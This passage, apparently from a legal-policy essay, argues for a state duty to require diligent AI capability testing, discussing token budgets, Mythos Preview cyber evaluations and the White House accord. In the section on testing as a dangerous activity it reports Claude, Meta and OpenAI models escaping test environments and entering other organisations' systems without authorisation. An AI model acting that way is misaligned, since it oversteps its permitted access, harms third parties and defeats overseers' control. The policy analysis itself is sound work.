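| Require an assessment before training and before release | Impact assessment in the Pulp Mills and San Juan road judgments | Result: the assessment exists and came first |
| Seek information that it lacks | The Commission's 2001 commentary and the climate opinion | Conduct |
| Require current methods | The Danube judgment, the seabed opinion and clauses on best available techniques | Conduct, compared with published practice |
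| Act on plausible warning signs | The seabed opinion | Conduct |
| Make more effort where the risk and its own capacity are greater | The 2001 articles and the climate opinion | Conduct |
| Justify the design of the tests | The whaling judgment | Result for having written reasons, conduct for their quality |
| Repeat the tests as knowledge grows | Monitoring in Pulp Mills, review of measures in the seabed opinion | Result if national law fixes the occasions, otherwise conduct |
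| Notify states that the model puts at risk | The Corfu Channel and San Juan road judgments, the 2001 articles | Result for giving notice, conduct for its quality |

Timing is more complicated for a model than for a road, because the model cannot be tested before it exists. Before training, a state could require only a preliminary check, based on the planned computing power and on what earlier models could do. Tests of the model itself would follow during training and again before release. A first test at release would be too late, because companies use models internally before then. For example, the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one.

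A regulator that receives a low score should ask how hard the testers tried. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether engineers could get better performance from the model. The regulator could ask for transcripts of the model's attempts, which may show that the model ran out of tokens or that a software bug made the task impossible.

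The duty to justify the test design would work much as it did for Japan's whale samples. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A regulator could adopt a similar rule and require a company to raise the token budget until growth is weak or explain why it stopped earlier. A judge could check compliance without knowing the best way to test a model. The rule is not foolproof, because a score may also level off when a time limit or a poor tool limits the model. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would record and defend such assumptions.

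The testing effort required must also have a limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In its example, a model that solves 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30 per cent with 50 million. If the trend continued, gaining another 25 percentage points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

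With a budget of 50 million tokens, each attempt cost AISI about 10 dollars on average. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about 3,550 dollars, and the same tests at 1.25 billion tokens might cost nearly 90,000 dollars. Either sum is small for a government, but designing good tasks and hiring people who can run them costs far more. The higher token budget would be reasonable for a model that already shows signs of serious hacking ability, but wasteful for a small translation model.

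### Research, release and solar geoengineering

Lawyers have had a similar debate about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. No state has deployed it, so lawyers have to ask what the prevention duty requires before a technology has done any harm. *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok, 2025) sets out three readings of the duty.

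On the strictest reading, states must forgo a technology unless they can rule out significant cross-border harm. On a middle reading, they may develop it if they observe safeguards such as prior assessment and transparency. On the weakest reading, they need only take steps to limit its side effects. Sulyok rejects the weakest reading because the established duty covers the risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened. The article finds strong arguments that deploying solar geoengineering would be unlawful even without a new treaty.

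A testing duty for AI fits the middle reading. A ban is harder to justify for AI than for geoengineering, because some scientists expect any deployment of geoengineering to harm other countries. A model that can find flaws in software may help a criminal break into a hospital's computer systems or help the hospital repair them, so the harm depends much more on who uses the model and under what controls. The strict reading would be more persuasive for a model that its developer could not control at all.

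Sulyok also writes that no judgment has yet found a breach of the forward-looking part of prevention without material harm. The San Juan road judgment is close to a counterexample, because failing to carry out an assessment was a breach even without proof of significant damage.

It is still unsettled whether geoengineering research requires as much care as deployment. An outdoor experiment may cause harm that a computer simulation of particles in the atmosphere does not. Opponents also fear that research will weaken efforts to cut emissions. At the 2024 UN Environment Assembly, Switzerland withdrew a proposal on geoengineering research after African countries objected.

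Testing AI can itself be a dangerous activity. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. A state that demanded thorough tests of hacking ability without requiring secure test environments could therefore cause the harm it was trying to prevent. The International Law Commission's guidelines on the atmosphere call for "prudence and caution" in geoengineering, and the same advice suits these tests.

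### The same tests in January and July 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to a few major technology companies to reduce the risks, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. A hypothetical case shows how this could change what diligence requires. A regulator reviews a company's cyber tests for one model in January 2026 and for the next in July, and the company used the same methods both times.

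| What the company did | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens | Defensible, because extra budget had rarely changed results until recently | Inadequate, because published tests show large gains beyond this limit |
| Used only short hacking puzzles | Defensible if the company explained what they left out | Inadequate, because a model has completed a long simulated attack |
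| Used older tests | Defensible while scores were well below the maximum | Inadequate for exploiting flaws, because the best models score near the maximum and harder tests exist |
| Tested only an early version of the model | Doubtful, because the company would release a different version | Inadequate, because the early and final versions of Mythos Preview differed greatly |

By July the regulator could read AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model was still making progress at 100 million tokens, forty times the hypothetical company's limit.

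*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, combines about fifteen cyber tests. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure the ability to exploit flaws. Some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they compared an early version and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

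The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Companies reported many more serious flaws after April, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code on which the best models could still improve. A regulator could not have blamed the company for failing to use a test that did not exist, but it could have required the company to acknowledge the gap and try the model on real software.

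None of this makes the January review negligent. A court would ask what a well-informed regulator should have known at the time, as the International Law Commission's objective view of risk and the intertemporal rule both require. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. It shortened this estimate to 4.7 months only in February 2026, and the study with Irregular followed in March. The new model then exceeded even the faster trend.

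The standard therefore rose in several steps rather than all at once on 7 April. A regulator that accepted the 2.5-million-token limit in late March would have had a weaker excuse than one that did so in January, although neither could have known the results for Mythos Preview. Even in January, a regulator could not have justified ignoring cyber risk altogether, because models had shown sophisticated cyber abilities throughout 2025, as IAPS notes.

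The regulator also has to review the January approval in light of later evidence. The older model may be able to do more than its score suggested, so in July a diligent regulator would ask the company to test it again with a larger budget. If the regulator did not ask, a court could judge that decision by what was known in July. AISI's methods will also become outdated. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests could not show whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI plans harder tests.

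### The White House accord

Several of the leading AI developers are American, so the United States is a useful country to measure against the Pulp Mills requirements of rules, enforcement and administrative control, even though it has not accepted such a duty over AI.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of control:

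1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

The first layer fits the proposed duty well because it covers capabilities and begins during training. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the companies' 3 December commitment to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" for a board committee to review compliance by then.

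Federal legislation is largely missing. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions possible future laws, and Trump called it morally binding. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner.

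State laws such as California's 2025 statute fill part of the gap, and international law treats the acts of a US state as acts of the United States. But the accord would carry little weight as legislation, like a sponsoring state's private agreement with a mining company in the 2011 seabed opinion. Trump published the accord, so outsiders can read it, but nobody can enforce it.

The administrative side is stronger. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a federal task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a separate framework from August, under which companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. This could allow officials to assess a model independently, but companies decide whether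 to take part, and the government keeps the framework's threshold secret.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the accord. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company that hired an auditor on 30 December and received the report two years later would have kept its promise. The companies choose and hire their own auditors and have agreed to develop safety standards together. An auditor may also confirm that the internal controls work without testing what the model can do. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord "formalizes industry self-regulation", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

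Voluntary standards can still acquire legal force. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that American courts could use them to decide what care a reasonable AI company would take. In 1932 a US court held that a tugboat owner had failed to take reasonable care by not supplying a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly had none, but the court reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court might reason similarly about an AI company that ignored the accord's standards. But a negligence claim normally comes after the harm, and a victim in another country may find it difficult to bring one.

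On this evidence, the United States would fall short of the proposed duty. It has the beginnings of administrative control, but few binding federal rules and almost no enforcement. The minimum standards could help if they are specific about testing and the government makes them legally binding.

### Objections to the duty

There is no scientific authority on AI comparable to the IPCC. The closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write with advice from people nominated by about 30 governments. foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition discussed cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition described real incidents. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries but not the text of this report, so they can more easily dispute it in court. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025.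 The panel will summarise research each year, but its mandate excludes military uses and it does not prescribe policy.

Annual reports may also be too slow. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. Judges could partly work around this with technical documents that both sides accept, as they did with the European reference document on pulp mills. They could also ask questions that require no consensus about danger, such as whether a score was still rising when the tests stopped. But they would still have no agreed source on how much hacking ability is too much.

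Full test results would be hard to publish because companies want to protect their methods, governments treat some cyber capabilities as matters of national security, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. Kierans and colleagues complain that companies' testing procedures are already opaque. The 2001 articles on prevention contain a compromise on confidential information. Under a similar compromise for AI tests, a regulator could see the full results and give other governments the main findings, the token budget and the known gaps. If a dispute reached a court and the state refused to explain its tests, the court could draw conclusions from the refusal, though the International Court of Justice declined to do so when Serbia withheld military records.

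Developers could fairly complain that methods change too quickly for anyone to comply. This is a good argument against writing a fixed token limit into law, since the limit would soon be too low for some tests and wasteful for others. A duty to use current methods and give reasons adapts more easily. Regulators could also borrow from the OSPAR Convention, which takes into account how long existing plants need to install new techniques. A company might get three months to adopt a new test for a model already in use, but have to apply it immediately to a new model.

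AI companies have most of the capacity for testing because they have the models, the computers and most of the specialists. Even AISI needed Anthropic to provide a version of Mythos Preview. A state with a major developer on its territory could require such access by law. Most states have no such developer, and under the climate opinion less could be expected of them. They could rely on tests by others, provided that those with the capacity share their results.

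The lack of a court is the hardest objection to answer. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, do not generally accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, but the judges would probably describe the duty in general terms and not examine whether a particular regulator accepted a weak test. National courts could apply the standard through their own law where that law allows it, as the Dutch court in The Hague did with the Netherlands' climate target.

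Without a court, the parts of the duty that produce a definite result would matter most, because other governments and the public can check them. They can find out whether national law requires an evaluation before release, and whether and when a developer's government sent a warning. But they cannot easily judge whether the testers tried hard enough unless the state publishes how the tests were run.
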